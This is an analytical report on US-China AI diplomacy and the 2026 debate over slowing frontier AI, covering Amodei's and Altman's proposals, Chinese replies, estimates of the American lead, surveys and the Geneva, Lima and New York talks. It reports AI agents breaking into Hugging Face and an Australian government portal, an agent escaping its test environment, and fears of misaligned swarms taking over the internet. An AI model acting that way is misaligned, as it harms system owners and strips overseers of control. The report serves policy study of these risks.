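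Both fears have Chinese versions. Cai warned that "AI security" should not become an all-purpose excuse for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. Lizzi Lee, a China analyst at the Asia Society, told the Associated Press that Beijing would likely ask what cooperation would consist of if Washington wants help with safety but also denies China the best chips (*Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

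The American and Chinese sceptics each assume that their own negotiators would get the worse of the bargain. They cannot both be right about the same agreement, because a deal that reduces the United States' lead is a relative gain for China, and vice versa.

The fear of leaks is strongest for joint laboratory work and much weaker for a telephone line. Even so, a warning that an agent broke out of its test environment could show a rival roughly what the agent can do. Officials could limit this by agreeing in advance what a warning has to contain. Wanting to stay ahead is also compatible with dialogue. McGuire wants tighter export controls to keep the maximum lead over China, yet MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as saying that even this would not rule out cooperation on safety. Tarun Chhabra led the American team at the only government talks on AI risk under Biden. In Senate testimony for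 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, Chhabra (2025) faulted the Biden administration for doing too little to extend America's lead.

### Amodei's arithmetic

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing the pace at which AI models improve, without stopping training, so that companies have time to make them safe and outsiders have time to confirm it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet.

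His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they can check compliance.

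Amodei argues that competition with China limits how much democracies can slow AI development. In a passage quoted by Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, he wrote that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". For example, a country that leads by eight months and delays itself by five still leads by three if its rival keeps the same pace. Amodei therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible, and favours export controls as a way to gain time for safety.

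He believes that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. But in a second essay, which Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) summarises, he estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By his own rule, then, the democracies could gain at most the low end of what he wants, and only by giving up their whole lead. The rest would have to come from a wider lead or from an agreement with China, so his plan can hardly do without such an agreement, which he presents as the hardest step.

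In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. He still wanted Washington to coordinate with Beijing on safety while keeping its export controls, and he praised the incident line the two governments had announced.

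The speed limit is a waiting period. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using any newly trained model that advances the frontier for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. If the United States led by six months, and the wait delayed each generation of American models by a full 90 days while Chinese companies did not wait, two generations would use up the lead. The actual loss would be smaller, because researchers and older models would keep working during the wait and Chinese companies that learn from American models would have less to learn from.

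Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### Altman's limits on superintelligence

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supported Amodei within days of the first essay. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports a September statement in which he promised that pacing would not mean stopping and said no competitive pressure on America could justify recklessness. He thought companies could begin without new laws and would most need government help with international coordination.

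Altman went further on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI statement with the company's president, Greg Brockman. They proposed limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people, which would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Under their proposal, companies would also have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman disclosed that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its strongest models in September so that staff could make them safer and more secure. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman admitted that this was not a natural position for him to be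 excited about.

OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, … , p_N to the N words or word fragments that actually come next, then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. A lower number means a better model. The result depends on the text and on how the model divides it into fragments. American and Chinese companies would have to agree on both, and would need text that none of their models had seen in training. A low perplexity also does not show whether a model is deceiving anyone, and OpenAI would use other evaluations alongside it. For the first threshold, OpenAI would look mainly at whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

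Altman and Brockman want companies to keep competing "commercially and nationally" under common standards. They do not mention China, explain how a Chinese company would come to accept such standards, or say what OpenAI would do if none did.

### Objections from America

Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial races make harm more likely, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public. A rule that slowed everyone would therefore suit Anthropic. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would regulate it. He also expected the largest companies to shape the rules and shut out newcomers.

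These objections are reasons to let someone other than Anthropic write the rules, but they do not show that the danger isn't real. Anthropic's six-week pause would also be an odd way to protect a lead if its competitors kept going. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but he doubts that Amodei has shown why a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He says Amodei does not explain which capabilities matter, how long a lead must last, or how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also count. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh those factors.

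Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, objects from the other direction in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, which makes China a weaker reason against slowing down. He wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. The answer would show whether China is Amodei's real reason for not supporting a pause, since he also cites AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely as reasons.

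### Replies from China

China's Foreign Ministry responded to the first essay on 14 September, ten days before Xi met Trump in Washington. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The Los Angeles Times reported that editorial writers at the state-run Global Times had already called the essay a Cold War playbook full of provisions for containing China. They had a point about the provisions, because Amodei had warned that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world and had asked Washington to keep restricting sales of chips and chip-making equipment. He had also called for Chinese cooperation in the same essay.

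China Daily, another state newspaper, called the proposed slowdown "self-serving" and compared the three American companies behind it (Elon Musk had also joined in) to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. But on the same day a Chinese standards body published an updated safety framework, drafted under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, which found that AI was moving towards recursive self-improvement. The framework called for vigilance in case the technology's speed and direction exceeded human control, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. Chinese officials therefore seem to share much of Amodei's diagnosis but object to his remedy, and above all to who would be in charge of it.

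Senior Chinese experts made much the same argument at a forum in Hong Kong in early December, after the second round of essays. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* relays an account from the South China Morning Post. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted the pace to be set by evidence and market forces rather than by powerful people with vested interests. His model was civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation, and he said companies should be required to report incidents.

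Xue Lan, who moderated the session, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it. This is a serious problem for Gao's proposal, since regulators cannot restrict only the dangerous systems if nobody can identify them beforehand. Amodei gives a similar reason for making every new frontier model wait. But Xue said that recursive self-improvement had already begun and leaned towards stronger continuous monitoring of models over slower development, according to DonanımHaber, a Turkish technology site.

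The Hong Kong panellists and Amodei disagree less than the headlines suggest. Gao's exception for systems that rewrite their own goals covers some of Amodei's fears. The panellists also saw room for safety cooperation with the United States, and Gong wanted the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. As far as these reports show, no panellist offered a Chinese slowdown in return for an American one.

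### How large is the American lead?

If Amodei's rule is right, the size of the lead determines how much time there is for safety. Estimates of the lead range from about three months to two years, mostly because they measure different things.

Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and writer, used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to calculate the gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). The best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download, is China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Epoch AI made a similar comparison for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). It had earlier compared American and Chinese models since 2023 using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scott Alexander counted chips instead in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race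 With China*.

| Estimate | What it compares | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best public closed models and Kimi K3.1 Pro, on general benchmarks | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Closed and open-weight models, on cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best American and best Chinese models, on its combined index | 7 months on average |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Frontier American and Chinese models | Rarely over 6 to 12 months |
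| Astral Codex Ten | Total computing power | Tenfold, worth 1 to 2 years |

Raschka's three-month figure covers only publicly available models. OpenAI and Anthropic both train models before they release them, and Anthropic has now put general releases on hold. A Chinese company could therefore narrow the gap in public models while the gap between the laboratories' internal models stayed the same or grew. The internal gap matters more for Amodei's purposes, because the models that speed up research do so before anyone outside can buy them.

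Leaders of Chinese AI companies have been cautious about their chances of overtaking American rivals. In January 2026, Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that a Chinese company would leap ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years at under 20%. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, said the gap "may actually be widening", according to Bloomberg's *China AI Leaders Warn of Widening Gap With US*. Zhipu had gone public that same week, which gave Tang a reason to sound more confident.

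Alexander concluded that safety rules are too small a burden to change the outcome of a race in which one side has ten times the computing power. That seems right for testing and reporting requirements, but less obviously so for a 90-day wait in every generation. He also thought that the Chinese did not really believe in recursive self-improvement, a view that is hard to maintain now, given the September framework.

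### Whether any lead would be enough

Qian doubts that better measurements would settle anything. On a trip to Washington, she heard from several people that the United States should first get further ahead and would then feel comfortable slowing down. When she asked how far ahead was enough, nobody had a clear answer. Chinese models have trailed on general benchmarks throughout the past year, yet Americans have kept describing China as catching up or about to win.

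Qian traces this to several beliefs about China's other strengths. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses nearly two-thirds of it, and power cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, though people point to prominent researchers who have gone home. Chinese surveillance produces a great deal of data, but little of it is the specialised kind that now drives progress. Qian judges that none of these strengths would let China overtake the United States during a slowdown. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against any regulation of the speed of AI development.

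As a defender of Amodei could point out, leads do disappear, one stolen model might erase several months at once, and caution about an authoritarian rival is not irrational. But these points don't establish how large a lead would be enough. An official who really meant to slow down once the lead was large enough could say in advance how large that is and who will measure it. Amodei comes closer to this than most, since he ties the permitted slowdown to the lead, but he does not say how much of the lead he would give up.

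### What researchers and the public think

The people quoted so far are prominent and most have a stake in the outcome, so surveys help show how typical their views are. The polls below all predate the Hugging Face attack and the pacing essays, and opinion may have changed since.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a late 2023 survey of AI researchers who had published at six leading venues. Roughly 15% of those contacted replied, 2,778 in all. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16%. Another group of respondents estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. That figure should be the lower of the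 two, since loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so the answers evidently depend a good deal on the wording. Researchers who worry about AI may also have been more likely to reply.

Hinton, who has put the chance of extinction within three decades at 10 to 20%, is more worried than the median researcher, but his view is not eccentric. Fewer of the people who build the technology agree with Trump, who said in September that the danger is a hoax.

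In 2024, the Pew Research Center polled 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts based in the United States for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. In both groups, a majority (58% of the public and 56% of the experts) worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

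In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether they preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then develops more slowly, or to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Four-fifths chose the rules and 9% chose speed. But about four-fifths also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Most Americans therefore want both safety rules and a US lead, which Amodei is trying to combine. Gallup did not ask how much of the lead they would trade for safety.

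There is less evidence on public opinion in China. In a 2024 Ipsos poll across 32 countries, 83% of Chinese respondents agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos cautions that its online sample in China is more urban, educated and affluent than the population as a whole. The question was also about products, and someone who likes a translation app may still fear superintelligence. After an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause on the largest AI experiments, a Beijing research centre led by the scientist Zeng Yi polled a non-representative sample of several hundred people in China. Fewer than 30% supported a pause of any length, while about 90% wanted every large model used in public services to follow a framework for ethics, safety and governance. Gao and Gong took much the same position in Hong Kong three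 years later.

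## US-China government talks, 2023 and 2024

US and Chinese officials held only one formal meeting on AI during Joe Biden's presidency, in Geneva in May 2024. Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to start such talks six months earlier at Woodside, California. When they met again in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Woodside

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at Filoli, a country house south of San Francisco, and agreed to establish government talks on AI (Xinhua, *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI*, 2023). According to the American readout (archived by the American Presidency Project), the talks were meant to address the risks of advanced AI systems and make AI safer. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) found the Chinese readout vaguer because it listed AI alongside other subjects for cooperation, such as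 counter-narcotics.

In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, proposed a global accord barring AI from authorising the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the decision, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. The Woodside summit did not lead to formal talks on the proposal. Biden's aides said only that Sullivan would keep discussing it with Wang Yi, China's foreign minister. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* judged the American goal too ambitious for two countries that had hardly discussed military AI with each other.

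Sullivan thinks Xi and Wang sincerely accepted that AI required some cooperation. But he told the Los Angeles Times that they felt much less urgency than the Americans did and expected a long process.

### Geneva

About nine officials from each country met for seven hours in a Geneva hotel on 14 May 2024, according to a Bloomberg report in The Japan Times (2024). American officials had played down expectations. According to *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'* (Han, 2024), they wanted to compare how the two countries define "risk" and "safety" and did not expect a joint statement.

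Each government published its aims before the talks and a readout afterwards. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) gives the American aims, and the White House readout has the same title. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) gives the Chinese aims. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) is an official English summary of the Chinese readout, and Geopolitechs published a fuller translation.

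| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | Tarun Chhabra (National Security Council) and Seth Center (State Department) | Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
| Also present | Commerce Department | Science and industry ministries, economic planners, internet regulator, the Party's foreign affairs office |
| Aims beforehand | Compare how each government understands and handles the risks of advanced AI | Discuss technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern" |
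| Complaint in the readout | Misuse of AI, including by China | American restrictions on Chinese AI |
| Preferred way forward | Open lines of communication between the two | The United Nations as the main channel |

The disagreement was visible in the two governments' announcements before the talks. China's listed "other issues of respective concern," which left room for export controls, and the American one had no matching item. After the talks, each government published its own complaint and left out the other's.

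Participants have since described the talks more bluntly. Center told NPR that the Americans took the presidents' instructions seriously, while the Chinese were courteous but sought geopolitical advantage (WVIA, *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit*, 2026). Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed runaway AI as an academic worry and quickly turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Singer argues in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted.

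The Economist's *MAD problem* (2026) goes further and reports that the Chinese officials refused to discuss safety until Washington lifted its chip controls. That is hard to reconcile with the readouts, since even the American one describes an exchange on how each country manages AI risk. The Chinese officials probably described their domestic rules in general terms and would not discuss loss of control. None of these accounts comes from a named Chinese participant.

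The complaint about China's choice of delegates is only partly fair. A diplomat responsible for relations with the United States led the delegation, but it should have had some relevant expertise because it included the internet regulator and the science and industry ministries, which help write and enforce China's AI rules. China also had some reason to bring up export controls, since the US delegation included the Commerce Department, which administers them.

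Sullivan thinks talk of systems escaping control seemed abstract to Chinese officials because they saw AI mainly as something to spread through the economy. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was also in Geneva, doubts that they were so uninformed, because Chinese technologists follow American AI closely. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports a different objection from some Chinese experts, who asked why a country without a federal AI law should lead the discussion of AI safety.

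### The two Lima readouts

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. The table compares the passages on AI in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and the Chinese foreign ministry's English text. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* reproduces both.

| Clause | American readout | Chinese readout in English |
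|---|---|---|
| Past dialogue on AI | "Candid and constructive" | The same |
| UN resolutions on AI | Each co-sponsored the other's | The same |
| Risks of AI systems | The leaders affirmed the need to address them | Absent |
| AI safety | The leaders affirmed the need to improve it | Absent |
| International cooperation | The leaders affirmed the need to improve it | The leaders affirmed the need to enhance it |
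| Benefits | "AI for good for all" | "AI for good and for all" |
| Nuclear weapons | The leaders "affirmed" the need for human control over the decision to use them | The leaders "stressed" the same need |
| Military AI in general | Consider the risks carefully and develop it prudently and responsibly | Absent |

The nuclear sentence is nearly identical in the two texts, so negotiators had probably agreed on its exact wording. The missing clauses are harder to explain. Beijing may have been unwilling to endorse general language on AI risk and military AI, or an editor may have shortened the English version. The nuclear sentence is the only specific restraint in both texts.

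Neither text describes the point as a promise. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that the American readout would state it as an agreement, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The published readout says the leaders affirmed a "need", which is weaker than agreeing to do something.

### What the nuclear sentence covers

The sentence rules out a machine that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons, such as software that detects incoming missiles and orders a counterstrike. Press reports have often described it more broadly. The Los Angeles Times, for example, described an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. But the sentence doesn't cover other parts of command and control, which also includes the satellites and radars that detect an attack, the planning of targets and the networks that carry orders.

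Early warning is the most worrying omission. Suppose an AI system reports to a Chinese general, with 98% confidence, that 40 missiles will land in nine minutes. If the country's leader orders retaliation, a human has controlled the decision, even if the missiles never existed. Software could also recommend targets and rank the options so that only one looks reasonable. The sentence does not specify how much time or information the human must have, or whether that person could realistically overrule the system.

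It also leaves out every other weapon. An autonomous drone could sink a submarine that carries nuclear missiles, or an AI-run cyberattack could disable the other side's warning system. Either might push a government towards nuclear war.

Two other texts used broader wording. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions, which covers early warning and advice as well as what happens after the order. In September 2024, about 60 countries at a summit in Seoul adopted a text on human control of nuclear weapons. That text applies to "all actions", as quoted in GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*, rather than to one decision. China attended but did not sign, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024).

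The Lima statement provides for no inspections or data exchange, and it doesn't define its terms. To check compliance, American inspectors would have to read the software in China's most secret system, and again after every update. Chinese inspectors would have to do the same in the United States. Each government would fear that the other's inspectors were learning how to disable its weapons. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) contrasts missiles and warheads, which can be counted, with algorithms, whose uses are much harder to discern.

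The lack of checks matters less for this promise than for most because it is so easy to keep. Sullivan said in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons. For the same reason, if a government keeps the promise, a rival learns little about whether it would honour a limit that required it to give something up.

### Why it took so long

Sullivan later called the statement the "lowest of low hanging fruit" in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), but persuading Beijing took a year, from Woodside to Lima. He had proposed a global accord in June 2023 and then pursued the subject with Wang in private. Just before the Geneva meeting, the United States was also urging China to join a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, according to Table.Media's *AI dialogue* (2024).

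Sullivan met Wang again on 27 and 28 August 2024, and met Xi on 29 August. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) lists AI safety and risk among the subjects discussed with Xi. The former American diplomat Kimmel writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that the two governments also had a working group on nuclear command and control that year. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who has taken part in unofficial talks on military AI, gives those talks more credit, saying in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that only years of quiet discussion had made the statement possible.

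Sullivan gives two reasons for China's hesitation. The first, he told the Los Angeles Times, is that Chinese officials naturally see any American initiative to limit a capability as a trap. The second is that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so a separate agreement with Washington would expose a difference between Beijing and Moscow. Tong Zhao, a Carnegie expert on nuclear arms control, told The Economist that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. The memory of the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century makes officials wary of any deal that might lock China into second place.

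These reasons explain the delay better than China's eventual agreement. When reporters in Lima asked Sullivan whether Beijing's position had changed, he said only that there had been no agreement at Woodside and there was one now. The narrower wording probably helped, and the setting may have too, since Xi could make the statement as Biden's equal instead of signing a text that other countries had drafted. Washington had little trouble with the substance because it had already adopted a stricter rule.

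### Did Geneva fail?

The Geneva meeting left the two sides no closer on loss of control, and even Sullivan, who defends it, concedes that it produced no significant results. Three months later, Sullivan and Wang agreed to hold another round "at an appropriate time", according to the Chinese account in Pekingnology's *Readouts of Wang Yi*. Diplomats often use that phrase when they have no date in mind, but it suggests that neither government had yet given up on the talks. The absence of a second session is therefore weaker evidence of failure than it looks.

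A more favorable reading is that the Geneva talks prepared the way for the Lima statement. Bloomberg reported that officials on both sides stressed that they wanted to prevent a computer from triggering a nuclear war. Sullivan writes that the delegations identified critical areas of risk that needed more work. Both Lima readouts mention the earlier AI dialogue before the sentence on nuclear weapons.

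The Lima statement would probably have been possible without the Geneva meeting. The American proposal was almost a year older than the meeting, and Sullivan and Wang already had their own channel for discussing it. China also declined to sign the Seoul text four months after Geneva, so the meeting had not settled the matter. Sullivan presents Geneva and the Lima statement as separate achievements, although he would have good reason to link them if one had led to the other. Geneva failed as a discussion of losing control of AI, but it may have shown that nuclear weapons were the one subject on which the two sides could agree.

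### Why the talks lapsed

Donald Trump's return to office does not fully explain why there was no second round of talks, because Biden's officials had eight months after Geneva to hold one. The two governments still disagreed about what belonged on the agenda. China wanted relief from chip controls, and Singer notes that the United States rejected any trade of chips for safety commitments. Xi complained about the controls again in Lima, and Biden defended them. That month, the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China.

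Beijing also had reasons to wait, since its officials felt less urgency and an American election was approaching. Many Chinese observers doubt that American commitments survive political changes in Washington, according to Geopolitechs. A week after the Geneva talks, RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, warned that a Trump administration might suspend the dialogue.

In Lima, Sullivan said he had no assurances that Trump's team would carry anything forward. During the transition he urged them to continue the AI dialogue, but found them far more laissez-faire and not particularly interested. For most of the following year, US-China dealings over AI were mainly about chips and computing power.

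Kimmel points out that political crises have ended many US-China dialogues. For instance, China suspended several in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The AI talks lapsed without such a crisis. Neither government had set a date for the next meeting, so the new White House did not have to cancel anything when it lost interest.

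## US-China government talks, 2025 and 2026

American and Chinese officials resumed formal talks on AI in New York on 20 September 2026, 28 months after the Geneva talks. Later that week, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to continue the dialogue and to set up an incident channel. They met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military operations, but China's published account of the meeting does not mention this. Neither government has published rules for the incident channel.

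### From Busan to Beijing

AI was a minor subject when Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations with China* (2025) is mostly about trade, including Chinese commitments on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and retaliation against American chipmakers. In the Chinese readout, Xi named AI among the areas where the two countries could cooperate, along with money laundering and infectious diseases. The meeting mattered to the later AI talks mainly because it produced a trade truce, and the officials who managed the truce later ran the AI dialogue too.

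The presidents discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026. On 14 May Bessent told CNBC that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking". He said they would set up a "protocol", in particular to keep non-state actors from obtaining the most powerful models. Five days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to launch a dialogue between governments, according to The Straits Times' *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*.

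The agreement to talk set no date or agenda and named no heads of delegation. In July, officials were still settling the dates of a first session, which they hoped to hold before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), relaying Reuters). It took four months to get from the Beijing summit to that session, compared with the six months Biden's officials had needed to get from Woodside to Geneva.

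The Beijing summit also created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. In May, the Council on Foreign Relations called the boards a "management device" and noted that the Board of Trade seemed to be for non-sensitive goods, which would leave out AI, advanced chips and export controls. By September, the two governments were discussing AI through the officials who handled trade, but not through the Board of Trade.

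### Why AI became urgent

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its Claude Mythos model to the public, because hackers could have used it to exploit flaws in software. The Straits Times cited the model as background to the Beijing agreement. US-China relations over technology were otherwise bad that spring. The White House had accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, and Beijing had blocked Meta from buying a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents.

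Over the summer, OpenAI's agents then broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The article quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who pointed out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that neither Beijing nor Washington has a clear way to assure the other that such an intrusion is not a deliberate attack. If the portal had belonged to the government of Guangdong, Chinese investigators would have traced the intrusion to an American company's computers and had no clear way to tell whether an American denial was sincere.

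When Bessent described the talks in May, he emphasised non-state actors getting hold of models, which is a problem of misuse. In September he also talked about agents that nobody can control. The timing suggests that the summer's incidents pushed loss of control up the American agenda, although Biden's delegates had already tried to discuss it in Geneva. A similar change is harder to find on the Chinese side. Xi spoke of forestalling loss of control in July, but the Chinese texts on the bilateral talks refer only to AI's risks and benefits in general.

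### New York

Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the New York talks, held during the eighth round of their trade negotiations. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also joined the meetings with He. China's Commerce Ministry called the AI discussion the "first dialogue" on the subject under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

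The Americans proposed the new arrangement. Bessent said afterwards that he wanted the two countries to share a view of their common goals and threats. According to ETTV America's *美中官員先會面 貝森特:討論設立美中AI對話機制*, the two sides agreed to discuss a protocol for defining serious AI dangers, such as uncontrollable agents. They also agreed to open a hotline and perhaps to talk again in Shenzhen two months later. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the communication channel was Bessent's main concern that weekend.

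Chip export controls seem to have stayed out of the discussion. This is a significant change from Geneva in 2024, when Beijing put its complaint about them in the readout, which it did not do this time. Commerce Ministry spokesman He Yadong listed the trade subjects of the New York round as tariff cuts, the two new boards, and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement made in Kuala Lumpur. He did not mention export controls, and he described the AI dialogue separately. His list may not be complete, and Chinese officials may well have complained about chips in private.

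Both governments counted the New York talks as the first round, since their announcements referred to the "next" exchange or round. Some later reports misnumber the talks. Yeni Şafak described the session due in November as the inaugural one, because the presidents announced the dialogue only at the end of the week of the New York talks.

### Why finance officials lead

A treasury secretary and a vice-premier for economic affairs are unusual choices to discuss runaway AI agents. Diplomats and security officials led the earlier Geneva talks.

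The most likely reason is that Bessent and He were already meeting. By September they had a working relationship, staff who knew one another, and a negotiating mechanism that had lasted through a trade war. Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, reports the Commerce Ministry's promise to keep in close contact on follow-up work "under" that mechanism. Beijing therefore treats the AI dialogue as part of the trade talks, whereas the White House presents it as a separate body.

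The arrangement has two advantages. Both men far outrank the officials who met in Geneva, and each can take a proposal straight to his president. They also have to meet on other business, so the AI talks are less likely to end as the Biden-era talks did, when nobody set a date for another meeting.

Neither the Treasury nor He's trade team tests AI models or commands armed forces, and an incident channel would need people who do these jobs. Putting AI in the same negotiations as tariffs and soybeans also makes it easier to trade one for another. China could offer cooperation on safety in return for chips, for example, or threaten to withdraw it in a dispute over rare earths. If the trade truce collapsed, the AI dialogue might well collapse with it. Bessent also does not control American chip policy. The Commerce Department administers export controls, and he had aired differences with its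 secretary, Howard Lutnick, over how strict the controls should be.

### The Washington texts

Xi's state visit ran from 23 to 25 September, and the White House released its list of results late on the final night. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American passage on AI at length, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese version. The two sides' accounts of the November meeting in Shenzhen are harder to compare, because the American claims come from interviews and a speech.

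| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| September: the dialogue | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on SI's risks and benefits | A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits |
| September: next meeting | "By November 2026" | In November |
| September: incidents | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A channel for AI-related incidents |
| September: the name | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such agreement |
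| November: work areas | Testing models before release, keeping human judgment in command, and an alert channel | Communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks |
| November: human control | Humans involved in military decisions, and no autonomous "major military actions" | AI always under human control, with no military clause |

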